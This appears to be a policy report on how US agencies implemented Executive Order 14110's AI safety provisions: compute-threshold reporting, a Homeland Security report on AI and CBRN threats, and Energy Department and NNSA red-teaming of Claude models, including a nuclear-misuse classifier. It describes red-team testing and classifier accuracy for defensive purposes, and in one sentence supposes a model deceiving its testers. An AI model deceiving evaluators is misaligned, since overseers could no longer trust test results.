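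The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have made this one-off survey a regular requirement. Every quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After filing a notification, the company would have to write to the bureau in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

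The proposal also changed the scope of the duty in several ways:

- It raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre. A company could no longer stay below the threshold by splitting a fast-linked cluster between two buildings.
- It counted fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, as training. The order had left this open.
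- It defined "company" to include universities and research centres.
- It left biological models to "a separate survey".

The binding text also applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A company training a video generator above that threshold would have had to notify BIS even if the model met none of the other criteria for a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k). That definition mattered at the next stage, because the bureau's questions would be about dual-use foundation models.

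BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range is surprisingly vague, since BIS had surveyed the same industry eight months earlier, but it may not have wanted to reveal who had answered. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15, which is small for firms that could afford such training runs.

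In its announcement, BIS described the reports as vital to ensuring that these technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". But the proposal contained no such standards, and a company that reported alarming test results would still have complied fully. In its comment (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended expanding the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices. It also asked for a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware, and a confidential channel through which AI company workers could report concerns. Without such a channel, BIS would have depended on each company's own account of its tests.

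Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the order was revoked a little over three months later, before BIS had finalized the rule. The AGORA archive still lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) as proposed. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only round of reporting in the public documents.

Commerce also used the compute threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control regulation it issued on 13 January 2025, before the change of administration. The rule was the first to restrict exports of model weights, and it used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The threshold was again 10^26, but crossing it had much heavier consequences than having to answer a questionnaire. Commerce began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was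 due to take effect, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Order 14110 also inspired the compute thresholds in several American bills, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

The case for counting operations begins with scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computation used to train a model and how well it predicts text. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for closer attention. Thresholds are also practical because a company can estimate the computation before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous skills only once it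 has a model to test.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The main difficulty is that better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold.

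*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists ways a model can gain abilities that its training total does not reflect. A developer can distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its answers, which produces similar abilities with far less computation. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in its original training. BIS's decision to count fine-tuning would have helped only partly, because if a second company downloaded a model and fine-tuned it for dangerous work, its own training run would still fall far below 10^26 operations.

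A model can also become more capable after training if its users give it more computation per question, for example by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though older models stop improving after a point and may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Regulators have no simple way to correct for this. If they added the computation spent on answers to the total, the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

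In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine. They accept that compute is imperfect and insufficient by itself, and think tests of a model's abilities should then inform what the regulator does. They therefore consider it a mistake to argue over whether compute thresholds or capability thresholds are better. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods.

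This defence fits section 4.2 well, because a company that crossed the threshold only had to answer questions. It fits the AI Diffusion Rule less well, because there the same threshold helped decide what a company could export. But even a first filter has to catch the dangerous models, because regulators may never hear of one it misses, whereas they can easily dismiss a harmless model it catches by mistake.

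Fixed thresholds also catch more models every year as companies build larger data centres. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median projections of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It also projected that the yearly increase would grow. A regulator might raise the threshold to keep the workload manageable, but Hooker's objection is a reason to lower it as a given capability takes less compute to train. Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but BIS kept 10^26 in its 2024 proposal.

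### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

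The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out that stage. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" matters because the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

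This is the strongest evidence so far against the order's compute threshold. In September 2024, BIS said the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which was reasonable for a rule meant to cover the next generation. Two years later, a leading company was releasing frontier models that would not have triggered a report. The public could not have known this from outside estimates, so a regulator without access to company records might have assumed the threshold was working.

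The proposed rule might have covered some of these models indirectly. If Anthropic trained even one model above 10^26, it would have had to notify BIS, which could then have asked for test results on "any developed dual-use foundation model". Read literally, that phrase includes the company's smaller models, but BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that the duty applied only to models that met the technical conditions. Under either reading, a company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have had nothing to report about them, however capable they were.

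The opening post on LessWrong called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might now be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were three times as efficient. A developer would then still need about 10^26 operations to match it. Both inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how the threshold could remain useful for the strongest models while missing many others close behind.

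Kaplan's article responded to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan valued loss as a research tool and shared Anthropic's own figures, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A company could keep a model's loss above an agreed limit and still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning.

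## The Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats

Section 4.4(a)(i) of the order addressed weapons more directly than the compute thresholds did. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and how AI might help counter such threats. The Secretary then had to send the president a report that assessed "the types of AI models that may present CBRN risks" and recommended ways of "regulating or overseeing" their training, deployment, publication and use, including requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails.

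### The office and its report

Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas gave the task to the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Most of them supplied police forces with training and radiation detectors, and supported the Secret Service, the Coast Guard and customs officers, rather than working on AI policy. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary in charge, had been a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney.

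Callahan said in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that her office's staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, and to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then repeatedly circulated their findings among other federal agencies. She told FedScoop (*DHS official*) that the Energy Department and independent model evaluators also contributed.

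The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024. The department announced it on 29 April but released only a fact sheet with excerpts. The full text followed on 21 June according to MeriTalk, or on 24 June according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

### The threat picture

The office was mainly concerned about access to knowledge. It warned that public AI tools could make it easier for malicious people to learn how to compose, develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Bloomberg Government quoted the report's reference to attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

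Callahan's assessment was less alarming than the headlines. On 1 July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and she wanted guardrails in place before it did. Speaking to FedScoop, she repeated a common comparison of using ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and said that student might become a graduate student as models improved. She thought people might be able to use such help to make something physical in three to five years, though she hoped it would still be hard.

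Callahan's account is compatible with the report, which was mostly about what could happen later. But her account is based on consultation, and she did not mention any experiment comparing people working with and without a model. NTIA's report on open weights reached a similar view of the present danger a month later. Neither finding is much evidence of how fast the danger would grow, which her forecast depended on.

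The main remaining obstacle was the laboratory. The office saw a possible way around it in "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet. According to Nextgov/FCW, it warned that attackers could use them to develop components of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously. Cloud labs do not remove the obstacle entirely, because their operators can screen customers and refuse suspicious work. Such screening would be a natural safeguard if operators were required to do it.

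Some chemical and biological models also had high failure rates, invented results or relied on questionable data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). The office expected them to become more accurate with further development, but Axios noted that some AI experts thought certain errors might be hard to fix. These errors probably hold back amateurs more than experts, because amateurs are less likely to recognise a wrong answer.

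The order named all four kinds of CBRN threat and stressed biology, but the office concentrated on chemistry and biology. Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI was further advanced in these fields and that some models had already been trained on chemical and biological formulas. Nuclear and radiological research often sits on closed or classified networks, where AI developers can't collect it. The Energy Department was also preparing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats. The office chose its focus based on how soon each problem might arise, and Callahan did not claim that chemical and biological weapons were worse than nuclear or radiological ones.

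The office also pointed to known gaps in American chemical and biological security rules and their enforcement. It thought these gaps, combined with wider use of AI, could lead to dangerous research results, including by accident. Callahan mentioned one such gap, telling Nover that it "would be great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. Congress had let that programme, which covered security at plants holding dangerous chemicals, lapse in 2023.

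AI research had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework," according to the report, as quoted in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Responsibility was spread across agencies that did not always share information easily. Companies had promised in July 2023 to test for these risks, but their methods differed. Callahan said that some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual safety staff, and others asked the government to examine their work.

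### The recommendations, from training data to the laboratory

Callahan told Nover the aim was "pathway defeat". Making a weapon takes many steps, and a defender who blocks an essential one can stop the whole attempt. The office proposed measures at several points along the pathway, beginning with a model's training data.

The report called for the government to develop criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive data in public databases that developers might use for training. FedScoop gave the example of genetic sequence information associated with toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Callahan admitted that data already on the internet would be very hard to protect. She saw more opportunity to protect subscription databases, whose owners could use know-your-customer checks to find out who wanted the data and why.

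Tse and colleagues cite later studies of filtered training data that make this one of the stronger proposals. But information about what makes a microbe dangerous also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. The office left the criteria for others to write, and those people would have to weigh the loss of that information.

The office proposed a standard framework for releasing models, in which outsiders would test a model before release and developers would report potential hazards afterwards. It also asked the government to support "granular release practices" for source code and weights, which presumably meant that a developer could publish some parts of a model and restrict others. MeriTalk reported a further recommendation to protect sensitive weights against theft, leaks and reverse engineering, for example by training staff to spot insider threats.

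Accounts differ on how much open models worried the office. According to Axios, the office argued that they would make it easier for attackers to engineer pathogens. Callahan told Nover that open-source models were not the report's focus and that she was more concerned about what a model contained. Her point is reasonable for a model that never learned anything dangerous, but the method of release still matters a great deal for one that did.

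The office recommended stricter access rules for specialised tools, including biological design tools and software for chemical retrosynthesis, which works backwards from a molecule to the ingredients and reactions that could produce it. Providers of high-risk tools would check their customers, and the government would issue guidance on models built specifically for biology or chemistry. The recommendations covered the small and narrow tools that section 3(k) leaves out.

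For general chatbots, the office recommended that the government develop standard questions, or lines of questioning, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. An answer can be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with several others, so testers would need to judge whole conversations. They would also need to decide whether an answer counts as dangerous when a library book contains the same information. If the government published the questions with the forbidden answers, attackers could learn from them.

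Callahan told the Washington AI Network that federal experts should turn their knowledge into unclassified tools that did not amount to a recipe. She wanted the government to give companies benchmarks and guidelines for their own tests, rather than red-team private models itself. This would have made results easier to compare, but the public would still have depended on each company to test honestly.

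Some of the necessary knowledge can't be made public. The office therefore proposed training model evaluators and red teams on particular high-risk materials and how attackers might spread them, provided the testers passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also proposed that federal agencies agree on what information about the overlap between AI and CBRN weapons to classify. These proposals addressed the office's finding that companies had uneven access to weapons experts.

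The office also took up an idea that Jeff Alstott of RAND had put to Congress in 2023, a safe harbour for people who report safety problems. Callahan told Nover that it would encourage laboratory staff and people selling products to speak up when something seemed wrong, and would protect those who did from civil or criminal prosecution, even if they had accidentally created a new threat themselves. She acknowledged that this protection might need new regulation, whereas the rest of the report relied on voluntary action and existing powers.

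The last safeguards concern the move from a digital design to physical material. FedScoop reported that the office suggested biological laboratories consider giving an official the responsibility to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier". The office also wanted more oversight of who could use remotely controlled laboratories. The order dealt separately with the companies that make synthetic DNA.

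Several other recommendations were for the government itself. Agencies would share intelligence about AI and CBRN threats with state, local and tribal authorities, and add these threats to the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy. A designated agency would teach policymakers, scientists and the public about the risks.

### Request and delivery

| What section 4.4(a)(i) requested | What the office delivered |
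|---|---|
| An evaluation of how AI could enable CBRN threats | An assessment mainly of chemical and biological threats |
| Consultation with government, company, academic and independent experts | Consultation with all four groups, and with foreign allies |
| The types of models that may present CBRN risks | Large language models, biological design tools, chemical retrosynthesis tools, and foundation models for biology or chemistry |
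| Recommendations for regulating or overseeing models | Measures for training, release and use, with no request for new regulatory powers |
| Requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails | A proposal to develop test questions and danger thresholds |
| The benefits of AI against CBRN threats | A survey of uses in detection, response and attribution |

The office was most specific about where to intervene, naming kinds of data and tools and proposing a definite route for training testers. It was much less specific about what would count as dangerous, which agency would decide, and what would happen to a company that ignored the advice. Anyone turning the recommendations into the "requirements" that the order mentioned would have had to settle those questions first.

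Nextgov/FCW noted that none of the recommendations was binding. Callahan defended this choice, telling FedScoop that regulation tends to be reactive and to answer "yesterday's problem". She said the office would first look for ways to use existing laws on export controls, foreign investment, technology transfer and intellectual property. She argued that having these powers in several agencies gave the government more than one way to act, and that it could go to Congress later if gaps remained.

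Export controls suit this purpose better than copyright because they already cover sensitive biological and chemical technology. Callahan suggested using copyright against someone who misused protected material to create a threat, but a person willing to build a biological weapon is unlikely to be deterred by an infringement suit. Copyright might be more useful to the owner of a scientific database who wants to stop an AI company from training on it.

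Callahan's experience is also a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. In the early 2000s she worked with companies that regulated their own online advertising. Their commitments were vague, each company applied them differently, and there was little enforcement. She told the Washington AI Network that the result was "a race to the bottom", in which companies could claim to comply without really doing so. For AI, she proposed giving developers clear, common standards, which would address the vagueness but not the lack of enforcement. She suggested that a company might face civil penalties for breaking its commitments, but did not explain which law would apply.

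### AI as a defence

The order also asked how AI could help counter CBRN threats. The office discussed tools that could trace an attack to its source, check compliance with international weapons agreements, or recognise signs of an attack before it happened, according to Axios. Airports and ports were already using AI to screen passengers and cargo. Other possible uses included disease surveillance and diagnosis.

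The office was also using AI itself. Callahan told Nover that AI helped refine the algorithms that identify radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological threats. AI also supported biosurveillance, the continuous search for signs of an outbreak or biological attack, by looking for possible threats in published information. The office could build on its existing equipment and programmes for this work, but most of its recommendations about AI models needed companies or other agencies to act.

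### What became of the recommendations and the office

After publication, a department spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing federal groups and would include AI in its threat assessments, planning and purchasing. Callahan said in July 2024 that an implementation plan was under way. She expected the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which had recently hired staff to work on chemical and biological threats, to be the main channel for reaching developers.

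There is little public evidence of what followed the Homeland Security report. The closest thing to a follow-up is the appendix on chemical and biological misuse that the institute added to its draft guidelines in January 2025. The report may have influenced the appendix, since the institute had taken part in the discussions behind it, but the order had also given the institute its own instructions. When the order was revoked later that month, the presidential instruction that had prompted the report ended too.

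Congress authorised the office for five years in December 2018 and let the authorisation expire, but continued to fund it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7512 Introduced* (2026). The House voted unanimously in 2023 to renew the authorisation, but Talking Points Memo reported that Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal with procedural moves. Callahan's staff therefore wrote part of the AI report while their office faced closure. She regarded the finished report as evidence of the office's value.

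In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was reportedly close to shutting the office down. Callahan, who had left by then, argued against closing it in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She mentioned AI in only one sentence, which said her staff had studied how it could "eventually" make weapons easier to develop. Her main arguments were about detecting attacks, protecting the World Cup and the Olympics, and the office's budget, less than 1 per cent of the department's.

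In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill to renew the office's authorisation until February 2027. Congress instead dismantled the office that spring through the department's annual spending law, as the administration had asked. The House passed the law on 30 April, according to fedbudgetguy in *Homeland Security Appropriations*. Legis1, a political news service, called the dismantling the administration's one major success in a law that rejected nine of its other significant proposals.

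The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, sets out where the work went, with amounts that total about $375 million. More than half of the money went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, mainly for training, a programme for protecting cities, and support for biological detection. CBRN risk assessment, the function closest to the AI report, moved to the department's Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans with about $33 million, which also had to pay for detection planning. The instructions for the transfer do not mention AI.

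Congress also told the Secretary to appoint a department-wide coordinator and to present plans for avoiding any "degradation" of the old office's functions. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a commentary on chemical security, thought some of the moves made sense, such as giving customs officers control of the radiation scanners at ports. But Coyle expected the subject to lose influence because a civil servant would replace an assistant secretary as coordinator. Such a loss would particularly matter for the AI recommendations, most of which depended on persuading other agencies and private companies.

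In September 2026, the department's Science and Technology Directorate, which took over about $54 million of the office's research and related support, was planning "large investments" in biosurveillance, according to *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). The directorate wanted more testing sites, partnerships with industry and new staff roles to lead the work. Its officials said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents, according to *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026).

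## The Energy Department's model tests and reports

Homeland Security had to write about dangerous models, while section 4.1(b) required the Energy Department to build evaluation tools and testbeds for them. The Energy Secretary had until 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing, to produce a plan for this work.

### What section 4.1(b) asked for

The text in the Federal Register required the tools to cover at least six kinds of threat or hazard: nuclear, non-proliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security. The department also had to develop guardrails against these risks, and to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". It had to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators, and to use existing tools where it could.

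This list only partly matches the order's three categories. It includes nuclear, biological and chemical threats but does not name radiological ones, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It also includes non-proliferation, which means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, often to governments, and so goes beyond the non-experts in section 3(k). The two infrastructure items describe what an attack would damage rather than its method, so they cover a cyberattack on the power grid but perhaps not a model that breaks into private email accounts. The list omits evasion of human control, even though a model that deceived its testers could make the results on every other subject unreliable.

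The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. This was sensible, because a test written for current models can quickly become too easy. This happened to Anthropic with a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.1 per cent. By the time the company tested its Claude 4 models in 2025, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. The Energy Department would have needed harder questions in reserve, or a way to approximate next year's models by giving current ones extra training and better tools.

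### What the department published

Section 4.1(b) did not require the Energy Department to publish anything or to send the president a report, although another part of section 4 required the Treasury to issue a public report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. The public documents include neither an Energy Department report on AI and CBRN weapons nor the department's plan for tools and testbeds.

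The department's publicity may have led people to expect such a report. The day after the signing, the Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023) announced that the department and the White House science office would evaluate the misuse of AI for CBRN threats, in consultation with Homeland Security. The order actually assigned the evaluation to Homeland Security, in consultation with the department and the science office. The Energy Department's separate report on nuclear threats was classified.

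The department's published material describes its role and facilities more than its findings. The fullest early account came from Helena Fu, director of its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, told a House committee in December that the department was already conducting red-teaming tests. She also listed its other tasks under the order, including work on testbeds and helping define which models and computing clusters companies had to report.

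In 2024 the department also published an assessment of AI in energy infrastructure under section 4.3(a)(i), which required agencies to assess how using AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. This requirement covers more than misuse, because a utility that relies on a faulty AI system could cause a blackout without any attacker.

Fu's testimony described how both problems affect the grid. Utilities are installing sensors that produce large amounts of data, which AI can turn into advice for grid operators. Attackers might target those AI tools or use other AI tools to improve their attacks. The national laboratories had therefore worked with companies and universities on software to detect and limit cyberattacks on local power networks. They were also setting up a software environment for red teams and a testbed with real equipment.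 An evaluator could use such a testbed to check whether an attack suggested by a model would work against real controls, which the model's answer alone can't show.

### The testbeds at seven laboratories

The Department of Energy had been building testbeds for decades before the order, largely to try out new kinds of computer. Its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked machines. Much of the page describes chips, such as Sandia National Laboratories' board of 48 brain-inspired SpiNNaker2 processors and the Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer. Engineers use these systems to find out which designs run AI fastest or with the least electricity.

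The seven testbeds should therefore not be counted as centres for testing dangerous models, though some teams do use them for red-teaming. The department says the machines suit this work because they can hold sensitive data, have the computing power to run large models, and give testers a neutral place to work. It has made the testbeds available to several other agencies and works with those agencies on tests of risks involving weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity, among other subjects. It has separate systems for open science, for controlled but unclassified information, and for classified data.

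The order's definition of a testbed calls for tests to be rigorous, repeatable and transparent. The department's best-known model tests were classified. Classified tests can be rigorous, and a second laboratory with cleared staff can replicate them, but they can't be transparent to the public.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. According to Fu, by December 2023 its laboratories were assessing how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices, and NNSA was working with companies to analyse the output of AI models. She argued that companies could not fully understand such threats alone, because intelligence and national security agencies hold much of the relevant information.

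NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that November. Its staff looked for ways people could misuse the model, for instance to develop a weapon. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

The tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic prepared for with help from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. A weapons expert who tests a chatbot may reveal secrets just by asking a precise question, and could reveal even more by correcting the answer. On an ordinary commercial service, the question would end up on a company's servers, so NNSA needed the model to run where its staff could ask freely.

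Anthropic disclosed which models the government tested, the dates and the setting, but it withheld the findings because of their sensitivity. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that those groups could run their own tests. The public therefore does not know whether the models gave an expert or an amateur any useful help.

### How the October 2024 memorandum divided the work

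Section 4.8 of the order called for a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models by subject and by level of secrecy.

| Subject | Who led | Setting | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified | Preliminary tests of at least two models before their release, by 22 April 2025 |
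| Offensive cyber threats | National Security Agency | Classified | Ability to run tests, by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | NNSA | Classified and unclassified | Ability to run tests, by 21 February 2025; first evaluations, by 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological threats | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute | Classified | Roadmap, by 22 May 2025; Energy Department pilot project, by 21 July 2025 |

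This arrangement filled some gaps in section 4.1(b). It added radiological risks, and it covered part of the order's third category by assigning the institute to test for autonomy, meaning whether models could carry out malicious behaviour on their own or automate the development of other models that could. The memorandum assigned no one to test models for threats to energy security, the last item on the department's original list.

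NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It had to write automated tests and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red teams, and work out the technical and legal means of moving models quickly into its facilities, whether they were government, proprietary or open-weight models. It had 30 days after receiving a model to finish an initial evaluation. Where appropriate, it also had to test versions fine-tuned or otherwise modified to perform better. Section 3(k) likewise took into account what a model could easily be made to do.

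The Energy Department then had to report to the president at least once a year, summarising the findings on every model, recommending any corrective action and judging whether the testing methods were adequate. Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer.

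The tests remained voluntary for private companies. NNSA could download and test an open model on its own, but it needed a company's cooperation to test a closed one.

Classified tests on chemistry and biology came last. The White House asked for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. The concern is understandable, because a government team that asks a model to help design a pathogen, and then checks whether the design would work, is doing some of what a weapons programme does. The same concern probably explains the phrase "solely for the purposes of guarding" in section 4.1(b).

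The day after the signing, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) said the department would coordinate assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. This somewhat overstated its role, because in the memorandum the department shares the planning of classified chemical and biological tests with two other bodies, and the AI Safety Institute leads the unclassified ones.

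Every testing deadline in the table fell after the change of president on 20 January 2025, so the next administration would have to build the system that Biden's officials had designed.

### The nuclear classifier

NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after the change of administration. On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, to detect attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) said the classifier was meant to distinguish a scientist's questions about reactors from a spy's questions about weapons.

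The two sides had to build it without showing each other everything they knew. NNSA couldn't hand over classified information, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they went about it:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. From what they learned, they drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
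3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
5. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

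The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts it missed, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. About 73 per cent of the test prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must therefore have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 per cent of benign prompts would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. The absence of false alarms in the test is encouraging, but it does not establish that they are rare.

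When almost all conversations are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 real attempts and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

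Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This result is better evidence than the artificial test, though a real attacker would try harder to sound innocent.

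Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The classifier is the clearest public example of the guardrails that section 4.1(b) had required, although Trump had revoked the order by then.

### Can outsiders check the results?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier is needed. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she called Anthropic's promise security theatre. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

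A model might combine public facts into something more sensitive than any of them, or help a user with an engineering problem the user already partly understands, even though Khlaaf is right that it can't recite a document it has never seen. The White House memorandum noted that AI systems had proved able to extract previously inaccessible insight from redacted data, and it told agencies to consider whether this should affect what they declassify. NNSA's tests could show whether Claude can do anything similar with nuclear physics. Because the answer is secret, neither Khlaaf, who doubts the danger, nor Anthropic can show the public whether it is real.

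Specialists outside government have the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum thinks physical barriers and mature security arrangements make the nuclear field safer from AI than biology or computer security. Yet its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) calls it "inherently difficult to determine" whether frontier AI could substantially increase nuclear risks. The paper notes that protecting a nuclear site depends partly on keeping attackers from learning how it is secured. A model with no information about weapon design might therefore still be dangerous because it helps someone plan a theft or an attack on a plant.

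Secrecy may also have discouraged research. The AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological and chemical ones, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025). The centre suggested that people may think they can't make progress without nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

For comparison, Anthropic published Claude 4's results on a 33-question test about biological weapons. It had decided that the model would cause concern if it matched or beat experts on more than 80 per cent of the questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, or about half. The company also warned that the scores were not very reliable, because people had graded the answers by hand. Readers can't see the questions, but they can object to the threshold, compare one model with the next and take the warning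 into account, none of which they can do with NNSA's evaluations.

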